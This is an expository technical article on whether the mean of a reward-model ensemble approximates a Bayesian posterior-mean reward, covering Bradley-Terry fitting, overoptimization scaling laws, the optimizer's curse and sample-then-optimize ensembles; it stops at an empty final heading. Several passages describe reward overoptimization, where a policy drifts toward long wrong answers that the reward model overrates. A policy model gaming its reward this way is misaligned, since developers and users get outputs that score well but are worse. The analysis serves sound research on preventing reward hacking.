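# Deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian posteriors, and whether a reward-model ensemble's mean is a posterior-mean reward

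## Reward models, deep ensembles and Bayesian posteriors

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share one design and one set of training data but start from different random weights. Practitioners average the members' outputs, usually to get a more accurate prediction than one network gives, and treat disagreement between members as a sign of how uncertain the prediction is. Bayesian statistics also produces a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty, by working out how probable each hypothesis that could explain the data is and averaging over the hypotheses with those probabilities as weights. The two methods end with similar arithmetic, but machine-learning researchers dispute whether they produce the same numbers.

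The dispute matters in practice for training language models. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give each response a score that stands in for its quality. These scores contain errors, so some developers train several reward models and average their scores. If the ensemble approximates the Bayesian calculation well, the average is close to the expected true reward of a response, given the comparisons. Otherwise, the average may still be useful, but it can't be interpreted this way.

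### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgments of short video clips. The data for a reward model therefore consist of comparisons: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label for the one a person preferred.

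Turning such labels into scores takes an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

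Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks a factual question and gets two answers, one brief and correct, the other long, polished and wrong. If their true rewards are 2 and 0 respectively, a labeler picks the brief answer with probability 88%. The remaining 12% accounts for haste, mistakes and differences of taste.

A reward model $r_\theta$ is typically a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimize

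$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response that the labeler preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one that lost. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label the person actually chose. Scores of 2 and 0 for the two answers cost 0.13 if the labeler picks the brief one and 2.13 if the labeler picks the long one. Minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the labels.

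The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), therefore shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. It also reports that the labelers who supplied its training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which gives an idea of how noisy the labels are.

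Averaging an ensemble's scores makes the most direct sense for reward models that output a single number, which are now the traditional kind. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift toward generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the judgment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that in mathematics and coding, a developer can often check an answer against a known solution.

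### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that produces the responses, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The simplest way to optimize the policy is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

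$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

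The solution to this problem is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. Because the score is exponentiated, modest errors in it can become large errors in behavior. With $\beta = 1$, a score that is 3 points too high for the long wrong answer multiplies that answer's odds relative to the brief one by about 20.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they optimized summarization policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

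Human judgments are too expensive to trace such a curve in detail. The first systematic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. Such a stand-in for the truth is called a gold reward. They had the gold model label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimized policies against those. The gold reward rose and then fell while the learned score went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these curves fit well:

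$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the size of the reward model and on its data. The first curve, for best-of-n, peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gold reward of $a^2/4b$, and everything beyond that is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold reward. In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no extra gold reward at a given divergence, though they warned that this could depend heavily on the training settings.

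They also worked out that if a reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would lag behind the score but never fall. Since it did fall, the errors cannot have been independent and normally distributed.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable gain in gold reward increases linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

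### A posterior over reward functions

A fitted reward model gives each response a single score and does not indicate how strongly the data support it. The Bayesian treatment keeps every hypothesis under consideration. Suppose the developer in the earlier example does not know what makes an answer good and considers three reward functions equally plausible. Two labelers then compare the two answers, and both pick the brief one.

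| Hypothesis: reward depends on | Reward, brief correct answer | Reward, long wrong answer | Chance that a labeler picks the brief answer | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 33% | 75% |
| Accuracy and length equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 24% |
| Length only | 0 | 2 | 12% | 33% | 1% |

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Here, the data are two picks in a row for the brief answer, and their likelihoods under the three hypotheses are 0.78, 0.25 and 0.01. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses given the data.

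A posterior sample is a hypothesis drawn at random with its posterior probability, so about 75 draws in 100 would be "accuracy only". A table with three rows can be summed in full, so sampling is unnecessary. In a neural network, each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and the full sum can't be computed. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) describes the practical substitute, which is to average over a limited number of approximate posterior samples.

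The Bayesian model average is the average of every hypothesis's prediction, weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability. It gives a 78% chance that a third labeler picks the brief answer (0.75 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.12). The posterior-mean reward, a response's expected true reward, uses the same weights and is 1.73 for the brief answer and 0.27 for the long one. Applying the logistic function to the difference of 1.46 gives 81%, so averaging rewards and averaging probabilities give slightly different results even in this small example.

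Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Here it is uncertainty about which row of the table is true, and it gives the brief answer's reward a posterior standard deviation of 0.47. More comparisons would shrink that standard deviation, but not the 12% of picks that go to the wrong answer even when accuracy is all that counts. Those picks reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible.

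The table also implies that the brief answer's reward lies between 1 and 2 with probability 99%. One prompt is not enough to test this, but a developer who knew the true rewards for a thousand prompts could count how many of the 99% intervals contain them. Coverage is the fraction of intervals with a given stated probability that contain the true value. If only 700 of the thousand do, coverage is 70% and the stated 99% is far too high.

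### The deep ensemble recipe

Neural networks whose weights have a posterior distribution already existed when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, looked for something easier. Such Bayesian networks, they noted, are often harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones, and their uncertainty estimates depend on a good prior. Their alternative has few steps:

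1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss qualifies, and the Bradley-Terry loss above is a case of it.
2. Start several networks, five by default, from different random weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order. Slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, chosen to raise the loss, are an optional extra.
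4. Average the predicted probabilities with equal weights.

The bootstrap, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on a random resample of the data. It made results worse here. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starting weights already lead networks to different solutions.

Deep ensemble training uses no explicit prior and does not sample members from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented it as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate hypotheses is true and gradually concentrates on it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues hold instead that deep ensembles are Bayesian, with a prior learned from the data.

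In the two-answer example, if five reward models each choose among the three hypotheses by highest likelihood on the two labels, all five choose "accuracy only". Their mean reward for the brief answer is 2, while the posterior mean is 1.73. Their spread (the variance or standard deviation of the members' outputs on one input) is zero, while the posterior's is 0.47. The outputs of real networks do vary, because many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. But that variation comes from random starts and the training procedure, and nothing in the ensemble method forces it to match the posterior.

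Researchers have averaged reward models for about as long as they have trained agents on human comparisons with deep networks. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward predictors, each on a bootstrap resample of the comparisons, normalized each predictor's scores separately and averaged the results. They also used disagreement among the predictors to choose which clips to show people next, expecting it to identify the most informative questions. They called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

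### From an average score to an expected reward

For $K$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ on a response, the ensemble mean and the spread are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. Reasons for using the ensemble mean vary. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) treats it as an estimate with lower variance than a single model's score, a claim that needs no prior or posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), by contrast, trains its ensemble to approximate the posterior over reward functions. *POETS* (2026) likewise treats its reward ensemble as a strong approximation to the Bayesian posterior.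 *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses ensemble members and posterior samples interchangeably in the same formulas.

Lower variance is a much weaker property than being the expected reward. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on a response into a part $c$ common to all members and a part $u_k$ of its own. If the parts are independent, the variance of the error in the mean is

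$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_k)}{K}$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first. The error $c$ depends on the response but is the same for every member, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose that long answers in the training comparisons were nearly always correct. All five reward models may then overrate long answers, including wrong ones. Their mean would be too high and their spread small, and a policy optimized against the mean would drift toward long wrong answers. If a Bayesian prior gave substantial probability to "accuracy only", the posterior would too, since such data hardly count against that hypothesis, and the posterior-mean reward for long wrong answers would be correspondingly lower.

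A reward-model ensemble gives any response an average score. Anyone optimizing a policy against that score has to decide whether it is the expected true reward.

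## What a true posterior-mean reward would guarantee

The posterior-mean reward has two guarantees that an arbitrary average of scores lacks. First, the policy that maximizes it also does best on average over the reward functions that might be true. Second, when a developer picks a response because its posterior mean is high, the response's true reward equals that mean on average. Ordinary estimates lack the second guarantee, even when they are unbiased.

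### One reward function in place of many

Write $D$ for all the data and $r$ for the unknown true reward function. The posterior-mean reward of a response is $m(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid D]$. If $r$ were known, the expected return of a policy would be

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Each reward enters this sum once, multiplied by a probability that depends only on the policy. The average over the posterior can therefore move inside the sum:

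$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi, r) \mid D\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, m(x,y)\Big] = J(\pi, m)$$

The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. In the two-answer example, a policy that gives the brief answer 80% of the time earns 1.6, 1.0 or 0.4, depending on which hypothesis is true. The posterior-weighted average of these returns is 1.44. Calculating the policy's return directly from the posterior-mean rewards of 1.73 and 0.27 also gives 1.44.

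*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves this for tasks with many steps, where an agent infers a reward function by watching an expert act. A policy's value in such a task is the sum of the rewards of all the states, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits that state. These weights do not depend on the rewards, so the same argument applies. Ramachandran and Amir estimated the mean by averaging reward functions drawn from the posterior.

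A KL penalty leaves the result intact, since it contains no reward and is therefore the same under every hypothesis:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi, r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \mid D\big] = J(\pi, m) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy is therefore the KL-penalized solution given earlier, with $m(x,y)$ in place of the learned score. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability, this policy picks the brief answer 81% of the time. Finding the best policy for each hypothesis and then averaging those policies gives 78%, which is slightly worse, so we have to average the rewards before optimizing the policy.

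The result also means that a developer who wants the highest expected reward can ignore how uncertain the rewards are. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) saw this as a drawback. They inferred a distribution over reward functions so that a simulated robot would avoid lava, a terrain its designer had forgotten about. Planning with the mean would have ignored the uncertainty in that distribution, so they planned for the worst of several posterior samples instead. Risk-averse scores like theirs, and the log-exponential scores that Hahami and colleagues derive, are designed to differ from expected reward.

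The theorem also assumes that no more information about the reward will arrive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot has watched the person make one of each. If the robot learns from this only that $\theta$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the mean is 1/2. Making 50 of each is then worth 50, and making 90 of one kind has an expected value of 45. Yet in two-thirds of that range, 90 of the right kind would be worth more than 50, so a robot that could ask a question first might do better than the plan that is best under the mean. Similarly, a developer who will collect new comparisons on the policy's outputs may have reason to try responses whose reward is uncertain, even if their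 posterior mean is lower.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer scores several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is unbiased, meaning that if the developer repeated the scoring many times with fresh errors, each response's scores would average to its true reward. The winning score will still tend to be too high, because a response is more likely to win when its error is positive.

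In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and measured it in simple cases. When three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, it exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let $V_i$ be the estimate of alternative $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the alternative with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Then

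$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because $\mu_j$ is the highest true value, and the second because $V_{i^*}$ is the highest estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages zero or more.

Disappointment shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the best alternative then usually wins on merit. It shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their paper gave 0.22 for three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, but Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and corrected the figure to 0.54. Errors that move all the estimates together also reduce the effect. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount doesn't favor any of them. (The error that an ensemble's members share is a different matter, since it varies from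 response to response.)

The winner's curse can arise with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers one proposed change to a system, which the developer accepts only if it measures as an improvement. If the change does harm of size $e$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $e$, accepted measurements are too high by about $1.53e$ on average. The average measured gain is therefore about half of $e$, although the true effect is a loss of $e$.

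### Why selection does not inflate a posterior mean

Now let $D$ include the scores of all the candidates, and let $\hat y$ be the response that the developer selects using $D$ and nothing else. Once $D$ is fixed, $\hat y$ is fixed too, so its expected true reward is simply the posterior mean of that response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat y) \mid D\big] = m(\hat y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat y) - m(\hat y)\big] = 0$$

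The second equation averages the first over all possible datasets. Neither equation depends on the number of candidates or the selection rule, so the posterior mean of the chosen response is right on average whether the developer takes the best of 10, the best of 10 million, or the longest.

Selecting the option with the highest posterior-mean reward avoids the optimizer's curse. A posterior mean is the average of the true reward given the data, and selection uses only those data, so this remains true for the selected option. An unbiased score equals a fixed true reward when averaged over the possible errors, but selecting the highest score favors options with positive errors, so the selected score tends to be too high.

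The statistician Philip Dawid observed that a posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity in advance or picked it after seeing the data. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Senn (2008) checked it by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. He drew groups of ten true values with variance 1 and added noise of variance 4. In 500 runs he kept a random member of the group, and in another 500 he kept the one with the highest measurement. Theory predicts that a true value is on average one-fifth of its measurement in both cases. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest measurements.

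### The best of 100 responses

Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds independent normal noise with variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores averages $2.51 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 3.55$.

For a response with score $v$, prior variance $\tau^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

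$$m = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, v$$

Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage. Here the fraction is one-half, so on average the winner's posterior mean and true reward are both 1.77, and the other half of its score is noise. Gao and colleagues use the same fraction to model what they call regressional Goodhart, the part of overoptimization that comes from selecting for noise. The learned score rises roughly linearly with $d$, and they suggest that the gap between its slope and the fitted coefficient $a$ indicates how much of the selection is for noise.

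If every score is equally noisy, halving them all doesn't change which response wins. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the more general point that the decision may be perfectly good, and the mistake is in the forecast of how well it will turn out.

Unequal noise also makes the decision worse. If 50 of the 100 responses have noise of variance 9 instead of 1, perhaps because they are unlike anything in the training comparisons, their scores have variance 10 and the right fraction for them is one-tenth. Nearly all the highest raw scores then come from this group.

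| Candidates and selection rule | Average score of the pick | Average posterior mean | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, highest score or highest posterior mean | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Half very noisy, highest score | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Half very noisy, highest posterior mean | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The response with the highest raw score now scores twice as high as before, but its true value is less than half what it was. Picking by posterior mean recovers most of the loss, since a noisy response would need a score of 16 to match a low-noise response that scores 3.2. The posterior mean is accurate in every row, even where the developer selected by raw score, but the developer gets the better selection only by ranking responses by posterior mean.

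*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction in reinforcement learning. Before a KL-penalized policy update, it shrinks an agent's estimate of each action's value by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, with a separate $\sigma^2$ for each action. Aggregate performance improved across tests that included small-board Go, chess and simulated robot control. Like the example above, the derivation assumes that errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent across actions.

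### Conditions

The averages above are exact only if several things hold:

- The prior and the likelihood are right. The true reward behaves like a draw from the prior, and the labels and scores contain the kind and amount of noise that the likelihood assumes.
- The average runs over the whole posterior, with the correct weights.
- The candidates carry no further information about the truth. Whatever produced or selected them had no knowledge of the true reward beyond the data behind the posterior.

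Getting the noise slightly wrong brings back the curse. Suppose the developer in the last example knows that the noise variance averages 5 but not that it differs between responses, and so divides every score by six. The winning score of 7.1 then gives a prediction of 1.2, but the response is worth only 0.7.

The prior also has to describe how the candidates relate to one another. Senn's formulas show how much this can matter. Take 100 candidates with noise of variance 1/2, one of which scores 3 while the other 99 average 1. If the true values are independent draws with variance 1, the posterior mean of the top candidate is 2, whatever the others score. Now suppose the prior for each candidate alone stays the same, but the candidates share an uncertain family average, as responses to one prompt probably do. The top candidate's posterior mean is then 1.67 if three-quarters of the prior variance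 lies in that average, and 2.19 if one-quarter does.

More data can't correct a prior that excludes the truth. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

The average of a few posterior samples only approximates the posterior mean, even when each sample is exact. In the equal-noise example, the average of five samples differs from the posterior mean by a random error with variance 0.1 for each response. A developer who picks the response with the highest such average out of 100 sees an estimated reward of 1.94 but gets a true reward of 1.62. With 20 samples, the figures are 1.82 and 1.73. The mean of an ensemble of five exact posterior samples would therefore still overstate the selected response's reward, though by much less than the raw scores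 do.

The condition about candidates fails if someone who knows that an answer is wrong writes it to appeal to labelers. The answer's presence among the candidates is then evidence against it, and a posterior computed from the comparisons alone leaves that evidence out. Ordinary optimization, such as best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, doesn't break the condition in this way, because it searches using only the score.

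Under search, however, this guarantee depends heavily on the prior being right. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian estimates correct for it. It then asks whether anyone can trust a prior to account for the problems with proposals that have been highly optimized to score well under that same prior. The derivation above shows that we can if the prior is exactly right. If the prior is slightly wrong about a rare kind of response, a strong search will tend to find that kind of response.

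### On average over worlds

Even when every condition is met, the second guarantee holds only on average over possible worlds, each with a true reward function drawn from the prior and data generated from it. In a particular world, the posterior mean of the selected response can be consistently wrong. If all 100 responses happen to be worth 0 and the noise has variance 1, the best score averages 2.51 and the corresponding posterior mean averages 1.25, so the selected response is nearly always worth less than its posterior mean. If one response is worth 4 and the rest are worth 0, the good response usually gets the best score, but its posterior mean is only about 2. The errors cancel when averaged over all possible worlds, weighted by their probability.

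A developer observes only one of the possible worlds that the posterior averages over. Averaging over many prompts can substitute for averaging over worlds if the errors on different prompts are independent, but not if they depend on a shared unknown. In the two-answer example, the developer expects a reward of 1.73 from the brief answer, but its true reward is 2, 1 or 0, depending on what makes an answer good in general. If the same hypothesis governs a thousand such prompts, their average true reward will also be 2, 1 or 0. A developer who measures disappointment against a gold reward therefore needs to allow for luck that is common to all the prompts.

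Both guarantees use only the posterior mean. An ensemble could have far too little spread, or intervals with very poor coverage, and still satisfy them if its mean were right. But the mean depends on how wide the prior is. If the developer in the equal-noise example had assumed a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the fraction would be 0.8, and the winner's posterior mean would average 2.84 while its true reward would average 1.77. With a flat prior there would be no shrinkage, so the posterior mean would equal the raw score and the winner's curse would remain uncorrected. Without an explicit prior, any shrinkage in a deep ensemble's mean has to come from the starting weights, the network design and the training procedure.

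## Training members that are exact posterior samples

For a linear model with normally distributed noise, a developer can train ensemble members that are exact posterior samples. The calculation shows which parts of training give an ensemble the right mean and which give it the right spread. Similar calculations exist for extremely wide neural networks, where the mean of an ordinary deep ensemble is a posterior mean, but only under a prior that nobody chose and only if the labels are assumed to contain no noise.

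### Sample-then-optimize

Linear regression predicts each label as a weighted sum of the input's features. Let the rows of $X$ hold the features of the training inputs, and let $y$ hold their labels. The Bayesian version assumes that each true weight comes from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and that each label is the true weighted sum plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior over the weights $w$ is then also normal:

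$$w \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(H^{-1}\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2},\; H^{-1}\Big), \qquad H = \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}$$

The matrix $H$ is the posterior's precision, with one term from the data and one from the prior.

Sample-then-optimize draws from this posterior by training. For each member, the developer does the following:

1. Draw weights $\tilde w$ from the prior.
2. Add fresh normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every label, which gives $\tilde y$.
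3. Find the weights that minimize the loss plus a penalty for distance from the drawn weights:

$$\frac{\|\tilde y - Xw\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\|w - \tilde w\|^2}{\tau^2}$$

Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented the method under this name at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces the idea to earlier work on random fields in astrophysics.

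The proof that the minimizer is a posterior sample is short, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sketch it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^* = H^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top \tilde y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\tilde w}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

This is a linear function of normal variables, so it is normal too, and only its mean and covariance need checking. The added noise and the prior draws both average zero, so the mean is the posterior mean. The covariance is

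$$H^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\Big)H^{-1} = H^{-1} H H^{-1} = H^{-1}$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the label noise and the second from the prior draws. They sum to $H$, so leaving out either one makes the spread too small.

The same minimizer has a second form, whose equivalence to the first *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) works out:

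$$w^* = \tilde w + \tau^2 X^\top\big(\tau^2 X X^\top + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}(\tilde y - X\tilde w)$$

Here a posterior sample is a prior draw plus a correction toward the data. Training a neural network is similar, since the network starts as a random function and then moves toward the labels.

The method works even when $H$ is too large to invert directly. In *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) used it to draw posterior samples for a linear approximation to an image classifier with 11 million weights.

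### One weight, then two

Suppose the model has one weight with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the only label is 2, with noise variance 1. The posterior is $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$. Sample-then-optimize minimizes $(\tilde y - w)^2 + (w - \tilde w)^2$, so each member ends at the midpoint between its noisy label $\tilde y$ and its prior draw $\tilde w$. The noisy labels have mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior draws have mean 0 and variance 1, so the midpoints have mean 1 and variance $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, which matches the posterior.

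Simpler training procedures give different results:

- Anchoring without label noise keeps the penalty toward $\tilde w$ but leaves the label at 2. The members still average 1, but their variance is only 0.25.
- Ordinary weight decay penalizes distance from zero instead of distance from a random draw. Every member ends at 1.
- With no penalty, every member ends at 2, wherever it started.

The model can also have a second weight, for a feature that no training input has. In a reward model, the first feature could be accuracy and the second the presence of legal advice, which none of the training responses gave. The data contain no information about the second weight, so its posterior equals its prior, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. A penalty toward $\tilde w$ moves this weight to its prior draw, which has the right distribution. Weight decay moves it to zero in every member. Without a penalty, the loss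 has no gradient in this weight, so it keeps its starting value. If the starting values come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, their spread is also right.

| Training procedure | First weight: mean, variance | Second weight: mean, variance | Prediction with both features: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Sample-then-optimize | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Anchoring, no label noise | 1, 0.25 | 0, 1 | 1, 1.25 |
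| Weight decay | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Random starts, no penalty | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

The last row is the closest to a standard deep ensemble. Random starting weights capture uncertainty about features that the data never cover, but none of the uncertainty that noisy labels leave about features the data do cover. The amount of uncertainty they capture depends on their scale. If the starting weights had variance 0.01, the ensemble's predictions about legal advice would also have variance 0.01. People usually choose that scale to make training run smoothly, so it may not reflect their beliefs about rewards.

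The posterior mean can be found without randomness. One network with the right amount of weight decay gives the posterior mean of 1 exactly, while the average of a few exact posterior samples only approximates it. Without a penalty, the ensemble's average is the raw observation, 2, however many members it has, so it has none of the shrinkage that protects a posterior mean from the optimizer's curse.

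Stopping training early can partly replace the penalty. If each member moves halfway from its random start to 2, the members average 1 with variance 0.25, as they do with anchoring and no label noise. With many weights, though, training fits some combinations of weights much faster than others, and in general no single stopping time shrinks every combination by the right amount.

### Anchored ensembles and randomized priors

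In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) applied anchoring without label noise to neural networks and called the method anchored ensembling. They proved that, for normal priors and likelihoods, the ensemble's mean matches the posterior mean, but its variance is generally too small.

Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct the variance. In the one-weight example, anchors with variance 2 instead of 1 give exactly 0.5. But the right amount of widening depends on how precisely the data determine the weights, and Pearce and colleagues note that calculating it is infeasible for all but the simplest models. They found that anchoring is exact without widening in two cases. The first is a weight about which the data contain no information. The second is a set of perfectly correlated weights, as when the data determine the sum of two weights very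 precisely but contain no information about their difference. They argue that neural networks partly meet both conditions, and on a small regression task their ensembles' predictions looked very similar to those of exact Bayesian methods.

Osband and colleagues put the prior draw into the function instead of the weights. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The developer trains the sum on noisy or resampled data. Near the training inputs, the trainable network learns to offset the random one, so the members agree, but nothing forces it to do so far from those inputs, where the members disagree. For a linear model, this method is equivalent to sample-then-optimize. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the members are not exact posterior samples when the network is nonlinear, and treat the linear result as a sanity check.

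Osband and colleagues tested the method on exploration. In one family of tasks, an agent had to accept a small negative reward at each of up to 60 steps to reach a single positive reward at the end. Only the ensemble with added random networks could learn the longest versions. Penalizing members for moving away from their initial weights gave little or no benefit, although the two methods are equivalent in a linear model. They suggest that in a large network, a penalty on the weights may barely constrain the outputs. The problem may be smaller for reward-model ensembles that anchor only a small output head, especially if the head is one linear layer on fixed features.

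Good exploration is weak evidence that an ensemble's mean is close to the posterior mean. An agent explores well if at least one member is optimistic about each unfamiliar state, which can happen even when the members' average is far from the posterior mean.

### Very wide networks

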